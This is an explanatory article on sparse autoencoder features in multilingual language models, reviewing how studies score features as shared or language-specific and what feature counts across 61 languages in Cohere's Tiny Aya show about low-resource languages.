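# Shared and language-specific sparse autoencoder features in low-resource languages

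## Sparse autoencoder features and low-resource languages

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and people can often name what a feature responds to, such as plural nouns, the past tense, or text in Thai script. Some features fire on the same thing in dozens of languages, while others fire only in one language, in one writing system, or on particular fragments of words.

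Most of what researchers know about the mixture of shared and language-specific features comes from languages with a lot of available text. Much less is known about languages with little text. A model may represent such a language with fewer features that carry meaning across languages, more features that only identify the language, or mainly features that respond to its alphabet and letter sequences. The SAE and the test sentences can also distort the results.

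### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens. A tokenizer, fixed before the model's training starts, splits text into these tokens using a set vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the token's running vector, which is called the residual stream.

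*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025) applies SAEs to the residual stream, while *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) applies them to the feed-forward output. The residual stream accumulates the output of all earlier layers, whereas the feed-forward output contains only what one layer adds, so the number of features found in one is a poor guide to the number in the other.

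*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which a model's representations of equivalent sentences in different languages converge in the middle layers and separate again near the end, where the model prepares to write in a particular language. For that reason alone, an SAE on a late layer should find more language-specific features than one on a middle layer.

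### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron, which is one number in an activation, often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find one that represents only plurals or only Yoruba. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has many more units than there are neurons and uses very few of them at a time, in the hope that each will respond to one thing.

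Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the general form as an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation on one token and contains $n$ numbers. The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by a row gives a score for how well the activation matches that feature. The bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. The result is $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, the strength at which each feature fires. The decoder then multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$,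 and adds the results to a constant $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. The sum $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ should be close to $\mathbf{x}$.

An SAE's full set of features is called its dictionary. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* studies a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. Each activation has 2,048 numbers, and the dictionary has 16,384 features, eight times as many. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, Andrylie and colleagues used dictionaries with about 131,000 features per layer.

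Training an SAE minimises the squared error $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$ without labels, under some pressure to keep few features active. The SAE therefore learns whatever directions best reconstruct its training activations with few active features, which is why *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) warns that English-only training text leaves the features of rarer patterns weak or missing.

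The number of features active on a token is called L0. Early SAEs kept it low with a penalty on the total strength of all features, which had the side effect of shrinking every strength towards zero. Two later methods avoid this. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$ and leaves scores above it untouched:

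$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which include both kinds, leave hundreds of features active out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU affects comparisons between languages. A TopK SAE activates almost exactly $k$ features on every token, Yoruba or English, so activation density (the mean number of features that fire per token of a language) cannot differ much between languages, whatever the model is doing. JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from token to token, so density can differ between languages. Cohere Labs trained at $k=64$ with BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, and then ran the SAEs with JumpReLU thresholds, which left about 140 features active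 on the average token. Cohere Labs acknowledge that some weak features then fire broadly and look like shared ones.

Some features also stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features were dead when they took no countermeasures. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that TopK blocks the training signal from reaching any feature it excludes, so a feature that drops out cannot recover. Trainers therefore add a second objective, which uses only the dead features for reconstruction. With that and a better starting point for the encoder, Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million.

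In experiments on synthetic data, however, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many features labeled "dead" still fire, but far too rarely for the test window to detect. If a language supplies one token in a million of an SAE's training text, a test window of ten million tokens will contain about ten tokens of it, so a working feature for one of its verb endings would probably look dead.

### What "low-resource" means

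Goyal, Gao and colleagues, whose translation benchmark most of the SAE studies rely on, define low-resource languages as those without a lot of training data. This is the sense that matters for a language model, but researchers also use others. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers and found no agreed definition of the term. The criteria included money and politics, speakers and digital devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has over the technology. Lack of labelled data was the most common, at 39.8%.

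These criteria can rank languages differently. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers and is endangered, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. Yet Cherokee has better digital support, and a well-known classification by data availability puts both languages in the same class.

Even a plain count of sentences gives different rankings depending on what one counts. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, list what the public collection OPUS held for each language:

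| Language | Script | Parallel data with English | Monolingual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 289M | 428M |
| Thai | Thai | 10.6M | 319M |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 3.3M | 104M |
| Javanese | Latin | 1.49M | 24.4M |
| Welsh | Latin | 826K | 12.7M |
| Irish | Latin | 329K | 1.54M |
| Yoruba | Latin | 171K | 1.59M |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | 160K | 9.41M |

Gujarati ranks last in parallel data but has six times as much monolingual text as Irish. These are public counts from 2021 and only roughly reflect the data any particular model was trained on.

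The SAE studies differ in the languages they cover. Deng and colleagues used English, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Andrylie and colleagues covered 15 languages. Hindi has the least parallel data of these, but still about 19 times as much as Yoruba. So neither study provides much direct evidence about low-resource languages. Cohere Labs covered 61 languages and based its low-resource analysis on Yoruba, Javanese and Amharic. Its SAE's training text did not include six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu).

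Scarce text also affects the tokenizer, which learns its tokens from a sample of text. Goyal and colleagues point out that a language with little data may get poor coverage, so the tokenizer splits its words into fragments. Cohere Labs counted active features per token and per character, and the ratio of the two counts implies that a token covers about 1.2 characters on average in Gujarati and about 2.9 in Irish.

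Differences in token count between languages can distort a feature's activation probability, the share of a language's tokens on which it fires. If a feature fires once in a sentence, on the last token of the word for "water", its activation probability is 5% in an English sentence of 20 tokens but 1.7% in a translation that needs 60 tokens, even if the model understood the word equally well in both.

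### The FLORES test sentences

To compare languages fairly, researchers need the same sentences in every language, and they nearly always take them from FLORES. Goyal and colleagues built the original dataset from 3,001 English sentences, about a third each from Wikinews, the children's books of Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professionals translated them into 101 languages, and a separate agency scored the results. The translations for 45 languages had to be redone before they passed. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended the dataset to 200 languages and labels each version by language and script, so Kashmiri appears twice, once in Arabic script and once in Devanagari. The dataset continues under the name FLORES+.

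Cohere Labs criticise FLORES for carrying the same named entities and Latin technical terms into every language. They also call it news-wire text, though two thirds of its sentences come from children's books and travel writing. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about names. It tested fake translations made up only of filler and names copied from the English, and these earned a non-zero translation score in every Latin-script language tested. A feature that fires on "London" will also fire on the Yoruba translation, so it will look shared even though it encodes nothing about Yoruba.

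Translation quality is a bigger worry. Taguchi and colleagues asked one native speaker per language to check the first 50 sentences in four languages. The speakers accepted 34 sentences as correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement. In the Jinghpaw version, translated back into English, people are told to organise the houses that blocked the way. A feature for protest should not fire on that sentence, and the cause would be the translation rather than the model. The numbers are rough because each language had only 50 sentences and one judge, but the gap between Japanese and Jinghpaw is too wide to attribute to the judges' taste.

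### Kinds of feature

A shared feature fires at comparable rates across many languages and scripts. Many shared features respond only to commas, digits or names. A shared concept feature responds to a meaning or a grammatical property. For example, one might fire on the word for "rain" in Yoruba, Hindi and Polish. Brinkmann and colleagues studied the middle layer of two models across 23 languages and found features that respond to plural nouns or the past tense in many of those languages.

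A language-specific feature fires mostly in one language. If it fires on most text in that language regardless of meaning, it is a language-identity feature. For example, a hypothetical Yoruba identity feature would fire on nearly every token of both a recipe and a court report in Yoruba. Other language-specific features are narrower, such as one Cohere Labs found that fires on the Javanese relative pronoun *sing* but not on the text in between.

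A script feature responds to a writing system. For example, it might fire on Devanagari letters whether the text is Hindi, Marathi or Nepali. A token feature responds to particular tokens or fragments, and could fire on a word-initial "ch" in Welsh, Spanish and English.

These kinds of feature can be hard to tell apart in practice. Cohere Labs report a feature that fires on almost all text in Thai script, but it could just as well be a language-identity feature for Thai, since hardly any other language uses that script. The same problem arises for Gujarati, but not for Yoruba, which shares the Latin alphabet with hundreds of languages. Token features can also be mistaken for language features, since some fragments appear almost only in one language. Deng and colleagues have evidence that at least some language features depend on more than the current token, because the Spanish ones fire more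 strongly on a French or Korean noun when Spanish text comes before it.

### Three hypotheses

One pessimistic hypothesis is that low-resource languages share fewer concept features with other languages. A model trained on little Yoruba text may never have linked Yoruba words to the representations it learned from English. If so, the features active on an English sentence should overlap less with those active on its Yoruba translation than with those active on its French translation. Researchers often measure this overlap by Jaccard similarity, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. Concept features should also fire at lower rates in Yoruba than in French. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for this general kind of gap between high-resource and "medium-to-low resource" languages in Google's Gemma.

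Brinkmann and colleagues reason that storing "plural" once takes less capacity than storing it again for every language, and that a model trained mostly on English may learn abstractions that make other languages easier to learn. This is a decent argument for expecting a language with little text to rely on shared features more than French does, because the model has seen too little of it to build separate ones. The opposing view predicts that such a language shares less than French does, but fragmented words and bad translations both bias the measurement towards that result.

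Low-resource languages may instead have more language-identity features, as they would if the model recognised the language but did little else with it. Yoruba, for example, would then have more features that fire throughout its text and nowhere else. Ablating these features, which means removing their directions while the model runs, should damage the model's Yoruba without affecting other languages.

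Counting language-specific features may be too crude a way to compare languages. *LangFIR* (2026) typically found fewer than five per language in Llama 3.1 8B, with English having the fewest. With numbers that small, one feature more or less can change the ranking, so the share of a token's active features that mark the language is probably a better measure. *LangFIR* analysed English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, so its data cannot show whether the count keeps rising as text gets scarcer.

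The last hypothesis is that apparent knowledge of a language is mostly script and token detection. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) states the general claim in its title, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* cites a finding that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features. The predictions are easy to tell from those of the other hypotheses. Changing the script should switch the features off even though the meaning stays the same, shuffling the words should barely affect them, and other languages in the same script should also activate them. The two Kashmiri versions in FLORES, which use different scripts, should share few features. Yoruba and Javanese should overlap with English more than Gujarati does because they use the Latin alphabet.

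More than one of these can be true of the same language, and in a TopK SAE they are not independent. The dictionaries that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B allow 32 active features per token. If five of those mark the language and another five the script, 22 remain for all other features, so a language could show fewer concept features only because other features filled the slots.

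## How a feature is scored as shared or language-specific

Testing any of these hypotheses means sorting a dictionary of tens of thousands of features into shared and language-specific ones. There are too many to read through, so researchers run text in several languages through the model and record how often, or how strongly, each feature fires in each language. They calculate scores from these records without using the words that the feature fired on, which causes most of the problems with the scores.

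### The difference in mean activation

Deng and colleagues noticed a feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B that had a high average strength on Chinese text and a very low one on the other nine languages. They built a score, $\nu$, out of that gap:

$$\mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_L|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{D}_L} f_s(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \gamma_s^L = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I\neq L}\mu_s^I, \qquad \nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

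Here $\mathcal{D}_L$ is the set of activations on the tokens of language $L$, and $f_s(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly feature $s$ fires on activation $\mathbf{x}$. The term $\mu$ is the feature's average strength in language $L$, counting tokens where it does not fire as zero, and $\gamma$ is the mean of that average over the other $K-1$ languages. Deng and colleagues computed $\nu$ on 100 sentences per language, ranked all features by it, and took the top few as that language's features. In most languages the first-ranked feature scored far above the rest, while a random feature scored close to zero.

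Because the method ranks features, it would return a "Yoruba feature" even if the SAE had learned nothing particular to Yoruba. The only sign of this would be the feature's small $\nu$.

A feature must fire often, strongly, or both to score high. A feature that fires on 50% of tokens at strength 1 has the same mean activation as one that fires on 1% of tokens at strength 50. A feature for a rare word will therefore rank low unless it fires very strongly.

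Because $\gamma$ averages over the other languages, a feature can also score as specific to one language when it fires strongly in a single close relative. Suppose a feature has a mean strength of 10 in French, 8 in Spanish and 0 in eight other languages. Then $\gamma$ for French is 8/9, and $\nu$ is about 9.1. A feature that fires only in French, with a mean of 8, has a $\nu$ of 8 and ranks below it. Something similar happened in Gemma 2 2B, where in six layers the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

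### Entropy of activation probabilities

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) uses only how often a feature fires. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced it for individual neurons in models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, and Andrylie and colleagues carried it over to SAE features. Let $p^k$ be the feature's activation probability in language $k$. Dividing each $p^k$ by the sum over all $l$ languages gives shares $q^k$ that add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of those shares:

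$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_{m=1}^{l} p^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} q^k \ln q^k$$

The score is 0 when a feature fires in only one language and $\ln l$ when it fires at the same rate in all $l$ languages.

For example, a feature might fire on 60% of Yoruba tokens and 2% of tokens in each of English, French and Hindi. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.66, gives shares of about 0.909 for Yoruba and 0.030 for each of the others. The entropy of these shares is about 0.40, with 0.087 from Yoruba and 0.106 from each of the other three languages. The maximum for four languages is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so this feature is strongly language-specific.

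Dividing every probability by a hundred leaves the shares unchanged, so LAPE is still 0.40, although the feature now fires on six Yoruba tokens in a thousand. Unlike $\nu$, entropy does not depend on how often a feature fires overall. The table shows both scores for five invented features, each with strength 10 whenever it fires.

| Invented feature | Yoruba | English | French | Hindi | LAPE | $\nu$ for Yoruba |
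|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba identity | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| Rare Yoruba concept | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Latin letters | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.39 | 0 |

LAPE gives the first two features the same score, and neither measure separates the comma from the rain.

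LAPE does not account for how often a feature fires, so it is unreliable for features that rarely fire. A feature that fires only once in the test corpus has a LAPE of 0, the most language-specific score possible. *Language-Specific Neurons* therefore added a minimum activation probability. According to Andrylie and colleagues, it set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, then classified the 1% of remaining neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to programming languages, warns that LAPE depends heavily on these thresholds.

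The 95th-percentile minimum used for neurons does not work for SAE features, because they fire too rarely. In Llama 2 70B, that percentile was 0.505, so a neuron had to fire on about half the tokens of some language. Andrylie and colleagues found that the same percentile for SAE features was 0.0007. In a corpus of 40,000 tokens, about the smallest they used, a feature could pass by firing 28 times.

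### The frequency rules of SAE-LAPE

Andrylie and colleagues replaced the percentile with their own rules and called the method SAE-LAPE. A feature must fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples of at least one language. It then belongs to every language in which its activation probability reaches half of its peak. A feature that belongs to only one language is language-specific.

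Of the five features in the table, only the Yoruba identity feature could count as language-specific. The Latin-letter feature would count as shared by three languages. The comma, rain and rare Yoruba concept features fail the 10% rule, so the analysis excludes them.

SAE-LAPE's rules select high-frequency features, as Andrylie and colleagues intended. So the method finds language-identity features, or something very close to them, and cannot find a concept that exists in only one language unless it appears in nearly every sentence. In a corpus of 1,000 Yoruba sentences, a feature for a Yoruba festival would have to fire in 980 of them. The Javanese relative-pronoun feature that Cohere Labs found would very likely miss this threshold too, because many sentences have no relative clause. A low count of language-specific features under SAE-LAPE is therefore no evidence that a model lacks knowledge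 peculiar to a language.

The rules also give reason to doubt some of the names given to these features. Andrylie and colleagues report a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one for "Brazil" and Korean ones for King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet. A feature that passed the 98% rule for Thai must fire in nearly every Thai sentence, and most Thai sentences do not mention Thailand. The feature probably fires weakly on most Thai text and most strongly on the country's name. A language model wrote the names from only the 40 strongest examples of each feature, and Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations miss the weaker activations.

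Because the score counts every firing equally, however weak, a feature labelled specific to one language can also respond strongly to others. One of the Japanese-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish-specific one responds more strongly to verb endings in Romance languages than to anything in Turkish. Both are labelled language-specific because they fire most often in Japanese and Turkish, respectively.

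The half-of-peak rule can label a feature language-specific even when it fires often in every language, because it compares the top language with each of the others separately. A feature that fires on 60% of French tokens and 29% of the tokens in each of the other 14 languages would count as French-specific. Its entropy would be 2.68, close to the maximum of 2.71 for a perfectly shared feature. As stated, the rules set no ceiling on entropy that would exclude this feature. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* uses the same two frequency rules but counts a feature as present in a language only if it fires there at least 80% as often as in its peak language. The higher threshold makes it easier for a feature to count as specific to a single language, because a second language can reach 79% of the peak without counting. For Gemma's JumpReLU SAEs, the study also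 kept only the 200 strongest features on each token.

### Counting sequences instead of tokens

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropy formula to cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input to a feed-forward step and uses sparse features to predict the output of that step and of the feed-forward steps in all later layers. These features closely resemble an SAE's, so the same scores work on them.

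They count differently, though. The test text consists of 600,000 sequences of 16 tokens, balanced across English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and a feature counts as active in a sequence if it fires on at least one of the 16 tokens. With $A_l(f)$ as the number of active sequences in language $l$, the score is

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

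rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Low values mean language-specific and high values multilingual.

Counting the sequences in which a feature fires, rather than the tokens, makes frequent features look more shared than they are. Suppose a feature fires on half of all Arabic tokens and a tenth of the tokens in each of the other four languages. Counted by token, its normalized entropy is about 0.81. If the firings were independent, the feature would appear at least once in practically every Arabic sequence and in 81% of the others, and its score would rise to nearly 1. Real firings come in clusters, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it. This makes identity features harder to find, because they fire on a large share of tokens.

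Harrasse and colleagues also compute the score using only the 100 sequences where each feature fires most strongly. This version would probably classify the Japanese feature from Llama 3.2 1B as Bulgarian. They report that the two versions behave similarly across layers, which supports the averages but doesn't show that the versions agree on any single feature. Their layer averages also weight each feature by how often it fires, so rare concept features have little influence on them.

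Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 does not make them comparable between studies. A feature that fires equally often in two languages and nowhere else has a normalized entropy of 0.43 in a sample of five languages and 0.17 in a sample of 61. The choice of languages also affects the score. A feature for something common to Yoruba and Igbo is scored as Yoruba-specific in a sample that leaves out Igbo, and no scoring formula can correct for the missing language.

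### Fixed shares

Cohere Labs first give each language the same total number of firings, so that languages with more active features per token do not dominate. They then call a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its firing is in one language, script-specific if at least 50% is in one writing system, and universal if its entropy across scripts is 0.70 or more. They call all other features "mixed".

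This scheme is easy to understand and, unlike SAE-LAPE, keeps rare features. However, the cut-offs are arbitrary, and Cohere Labs say they did not try others.

There is also no category for a feature shared by a few related languages. Irish and Welsh both change the first consonant of a word in certain grammatical positions. A feature that fired equally on this pattern in both languages would have a 50% share in each, which is below the cut-off for a language feature. It would fire only in Latin script, so it would count as a script feature, although the pattern has nothing to do with the Latin alphabet.

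### Overlap between sets of features

The scores so far rate one feature at a time. Jaccard similarity compares two sets of features, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

What the overlap between two languages' feature sets means depends on how the sets were chosen. Testing the first hypothesis requires comparing the features that fire on a sentence with those that fire on its translation. Andrylie and colleagues instead compared the sets of shared features that SAE-LAPE assigned to each language. English was closest to German, the Romance languages were close to one another, and Russian was close to Bulgarian. These sets contain only high-frequency features, so the result shows that related languages have common grammatical and spelling patterns. It provides little evidence about whether they share concepts such as rain.

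The measured overlap between languages can depend heavily on which set of features is compared. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examined SAE features involved in spatial reasoning and found partial overlap between languages when it ranked the features by how often they fired. The overlap was substantially lower when it ranked them by how much they contributed to the model's answer, so a feature can be active in two languages but contribute to the answer in only one.

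Sentence overlap also needs a baseline from unrelated text. An English sentence about rain and a Yoruba sentence about a court case will both activate features for commas, capital letters and the beginnings of sentences, so their similarity is well above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that English and French translations have a similarity of 0.33 and unrelated English and French sentences 0.27, while the figures for English and Yoruba are 0.18 and 0.13. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.06 for French and 0.05 for Yoruba, so the part that depends on meaning is similar for both, although the raw similarity is nearly twice as high for French. The unrelated sentences have to come from the same pair of languages as the translations, because French has more spelling in common with English than Yoruba does.

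This baseline does not remove every bias. Names carried over into the translation are missing from the unrelated sentence, so they still count as shared meaning unless the researcher excludes them. Differences in set size also limit the similarity. If 100 features fire on one sentence and 300 on its translation, the similarity cannot exceed 0.33, even if all 100 are among the 300. A language that the tokenizer splits into many fragments will tend to have the larger set, because more tokens give more features a chance to fire.

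### Why "universal" does not mean "shared concept"

A feature that fires at the same rate in every language gets the highest possible entropy, whatever it responds to. To check what such features are, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a problem, ranked them by consistency, and looked at the text where they fired most strongly.

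Of the nine features it describes, six fire on full stops and colons between the reasoning and the answer, and two on tokens that begin a reasoning step or a change of format. The only one that is linguistic in any interesting sense fires on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English, "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish, and on a colon in Chinese. These proportions would not hold for ordinary text, because the features come from positions just before the answer, where punctuation is more likely. All nine count as widely shared, but at most one is a shared concept feature.

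A feature can fire at the same rate in every language without responding to the same thing in each. If it fired on the word for "rain" in English, a common suffix in Hindi and a comma in Yoruba, and the rates happened to match, it would look universal. Establishing a shared concept requires checking that the feature fires on corresponding words in translations. It also helps to know that the model uses the feature. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by ablating only the multilingual features, and a classifier's performance fell to near chance across languages.

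Some universal features look like concepts. Cohere Labs shows one that fires on ordinals in six scripts. Identifying it required reading the text it fires on, and the automatic labels are not a safe substitute for this. One feature labelled as Japanese politeness fired most strongly on a Tamil token.

### Languages that are alone in their script

If a sample includes Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, a feature that detects Devanagari fires in all three languages and a feature that identifies Hindi fires only in Hindi, so their entropies differ. If the sample includes Hindi but not Marathi or Nepali, both features fire on most Hindi tokens and nowhere else. Their activation probabilities are then identical in every language, so any score computed from those probabilities gives both features the same value. $\nu$ can also fail to separate them, because their mean activation strengths can be identical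 too.

In much of the existing evidence, a feature scored as language-specific could equally be script-specific, because its language is the only one in the study written in that script. This is true of Hindi, Thai and Korean among the 15 languages studied by Andrylie and colleagues, Korean, Thai and Arabic among the ten studied by Deng and colleagues, and Arabic and Chinese among the five studied by Harrasse and colleagues.

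If Thai is the only language in the sample written in Thai script, a feature's share of firing in Thai equals its share in Thai script. A feature with a share of 0.55 passes the fixed cut-off for script but not the one for language, so it counts as a script feature. At 0.65 it passes both. The label therefore depends on the gap between the two chosen cut-offs, not on whether the feature tracks the language or the script.

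Adding languages to the sample separates features that detect a script from features that detect a language for Devanagari, but not for Thai or Gujarati. Those require writing the same sentences in another script and checking whether the feature still fires. Yoruba has a similar problem, although it uses the Latin alphabet. A feature that detects only its letters with a dot underneath, such as ẹ, ọ and ṣ, will look Yoruba-specific in any sample where no other language uses them.

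## Feature counts across 61 languages in Tiny Aya

The analysis of Tiny Aya covers 61 languages, about four times as many as Andrylie and colleagues studied, and it keeps features that rarely fire. Farseen Shaikh, Matthew Nguyen and Tra My Nguyen did the work in a mentored research programme after the model's release (Cohere, *Tiny Aya in the wild*, 2026). They published it as a Cohere Labs blog post with the code and trained SAEs, so other researchers can rerun the counts. They also announced a follow-up paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

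### The model and its SAEs

Tiny Aya's developers tried to keep English and a few other large languages from dominating the model. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they chose text for the tokenizer by weighting each language by its amount of data and by its group, meaning the languages with the same family and script. They used the same groups to balance low-resource languages in the pretraining text. French makes up 1.8% of the fine-tuning data and Yoruba 0.9%, whereas in the public parallel text that Goyal and colleagues counted, French has about 1,700 times as much as Yoruba. Salamanca and colleagues closed much of that gap with machine translation.

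Tiny Aya had more balanced training than most models, and this shows in some tests of its ability. On open-ended questions in 66 languages, graded by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Tiny Aya Global averaged 86.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6.2 across languages. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model of similar size, averaged 77.6 with a standard deviation of 24.9. But Tiny Aya isn't equally good at all its languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found a strong skew towards the best-resourced languages, with weak results on low- and mid-resource ones.

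Cohere Labs trained one SAE on each of the model's four versions: Global (all regions), Fire (South Asia), Earth (Africa and West Asia), and Water (Asia-Pacific and Europe). The training text came from the web corpus CulturaX and was balanced across languages, though six African languages were missing. The Global SAE reproduces 95% of the variance in the activations, and only 0.1% of its features are dead. These are good figures, but they are averages, so they don't show whether the SAE reconstructs Yoruba as well as English.

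All four SAEs use layer 28 of 36. Cohere Labs picked a late-middle layer because they expected its features to be abstract and not tied to individual tokens. Based on the earlier work on layers, a middle layer would probably have fewer language-specific features. To count features, Cohere Labs ran the full FLORES test split, about 1,000 sentences per language, through each version.

### Activation density

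About 645 of the Global SAE's 16,384 features fire on the average Irish token, compared with about 143 for English and about 90 for Gujarati. The table lists these counts alongside Salamanca and colleagues' figures for each language's share of the fine-tuning data and Tiny Aya Global's ChrF score when translating FLORES sentences from English. ChrF measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the character sequences in the model's translation match those in a human one.

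| Language | Features per token | Share of fine-tuning data | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 645 | 1.0% | 0.47 |
| Welsh | 398 | 1.1% | 0.58 |
| Yoruba | 218 | 0.9% | 0.13 |
| Malagasy | 218 | 0.9% | 0.38 |
| Maltese | 215 | 1.0% | 0.52 |
| Polish | 215 | 1.4% | 0.45 |
| English | 143 | 13.8% | – |
| Hindi | 103 | 1.7% | 0.50 |
| Marathi | 101 | 1.1% | 0.39 |
| Gujarati | 90 | 1.1% | 0.44 |

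The amount of available text does not explain this ranking. Yoruba and Gujarati have almost the same amount of public parallel text with English, but Yoruba's density is 2.4 times as high. Polish has far more text than Maltese, but their densities are the same. The four lowest densities belong to Gujarati, Marathi, Hindi and Nepali (about 105). These languages are related, but Hindi has eleven times as much public monolingual text as Gujarati. The six highest densities belong to languages written in the Latin alphabet. Family or script seems to matter more than the amount of text, although this is a rough impression from the eleven languages with published figures.

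Density is also a poor guide to how well the model translates into a language. Yoruba and Malagasy have the same density but very different ChrF scores, while Irish and Gujarati are at opposite ends of the density ranking and score about the same. ChrF is not strictly comparable between languages, because spelling and word length affect it. It also measures the model's writing, while density comes from text the model reads. Cohere's summary is right that the project found no evidence that density directly explains quality, but the team did not compare the two across languages, so this comparison is more direct than any in the original study.

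Cohere Labs leave open what a high density means. The model may represent Irish in more detail, it may encode the same information several times, or the SAE may reconstruct Irish with more, weaker features. The last possibility is serious because Cohere Labs counted features with looser thresholds than they used in training. A feature that barely clears its threshold counts as much as one that fires strongly, so a language with hundreds of barely active features will look very dense.

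A cap of 200 features per token, like the one in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, would cut the ratio of Irish to Gujarati feature counts from about seven to just over two. But it would also hide any real difference. Removing the weakest features and measuring how much worse the reconstruction of Irish becomes would be more informative. If the reconstruction hardly changes, most of the 645 features contribute very little.

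### Is density an effect of the tokenizer?

If a tokenizer splits words into small fragments, features for the fragments might fire as well as features for the whole words, which would raise density. Cohere Labs tested this by comparing density with fragmentation across the 61 languages. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.40 to 0.10, so there is no clear relationship. The Indic scripts are the most fragmented, even though Salamanca and colleagues report that their tokenizer needs fewer tokens per character for Gujarati than three competing ones, and they are also among the least dense.

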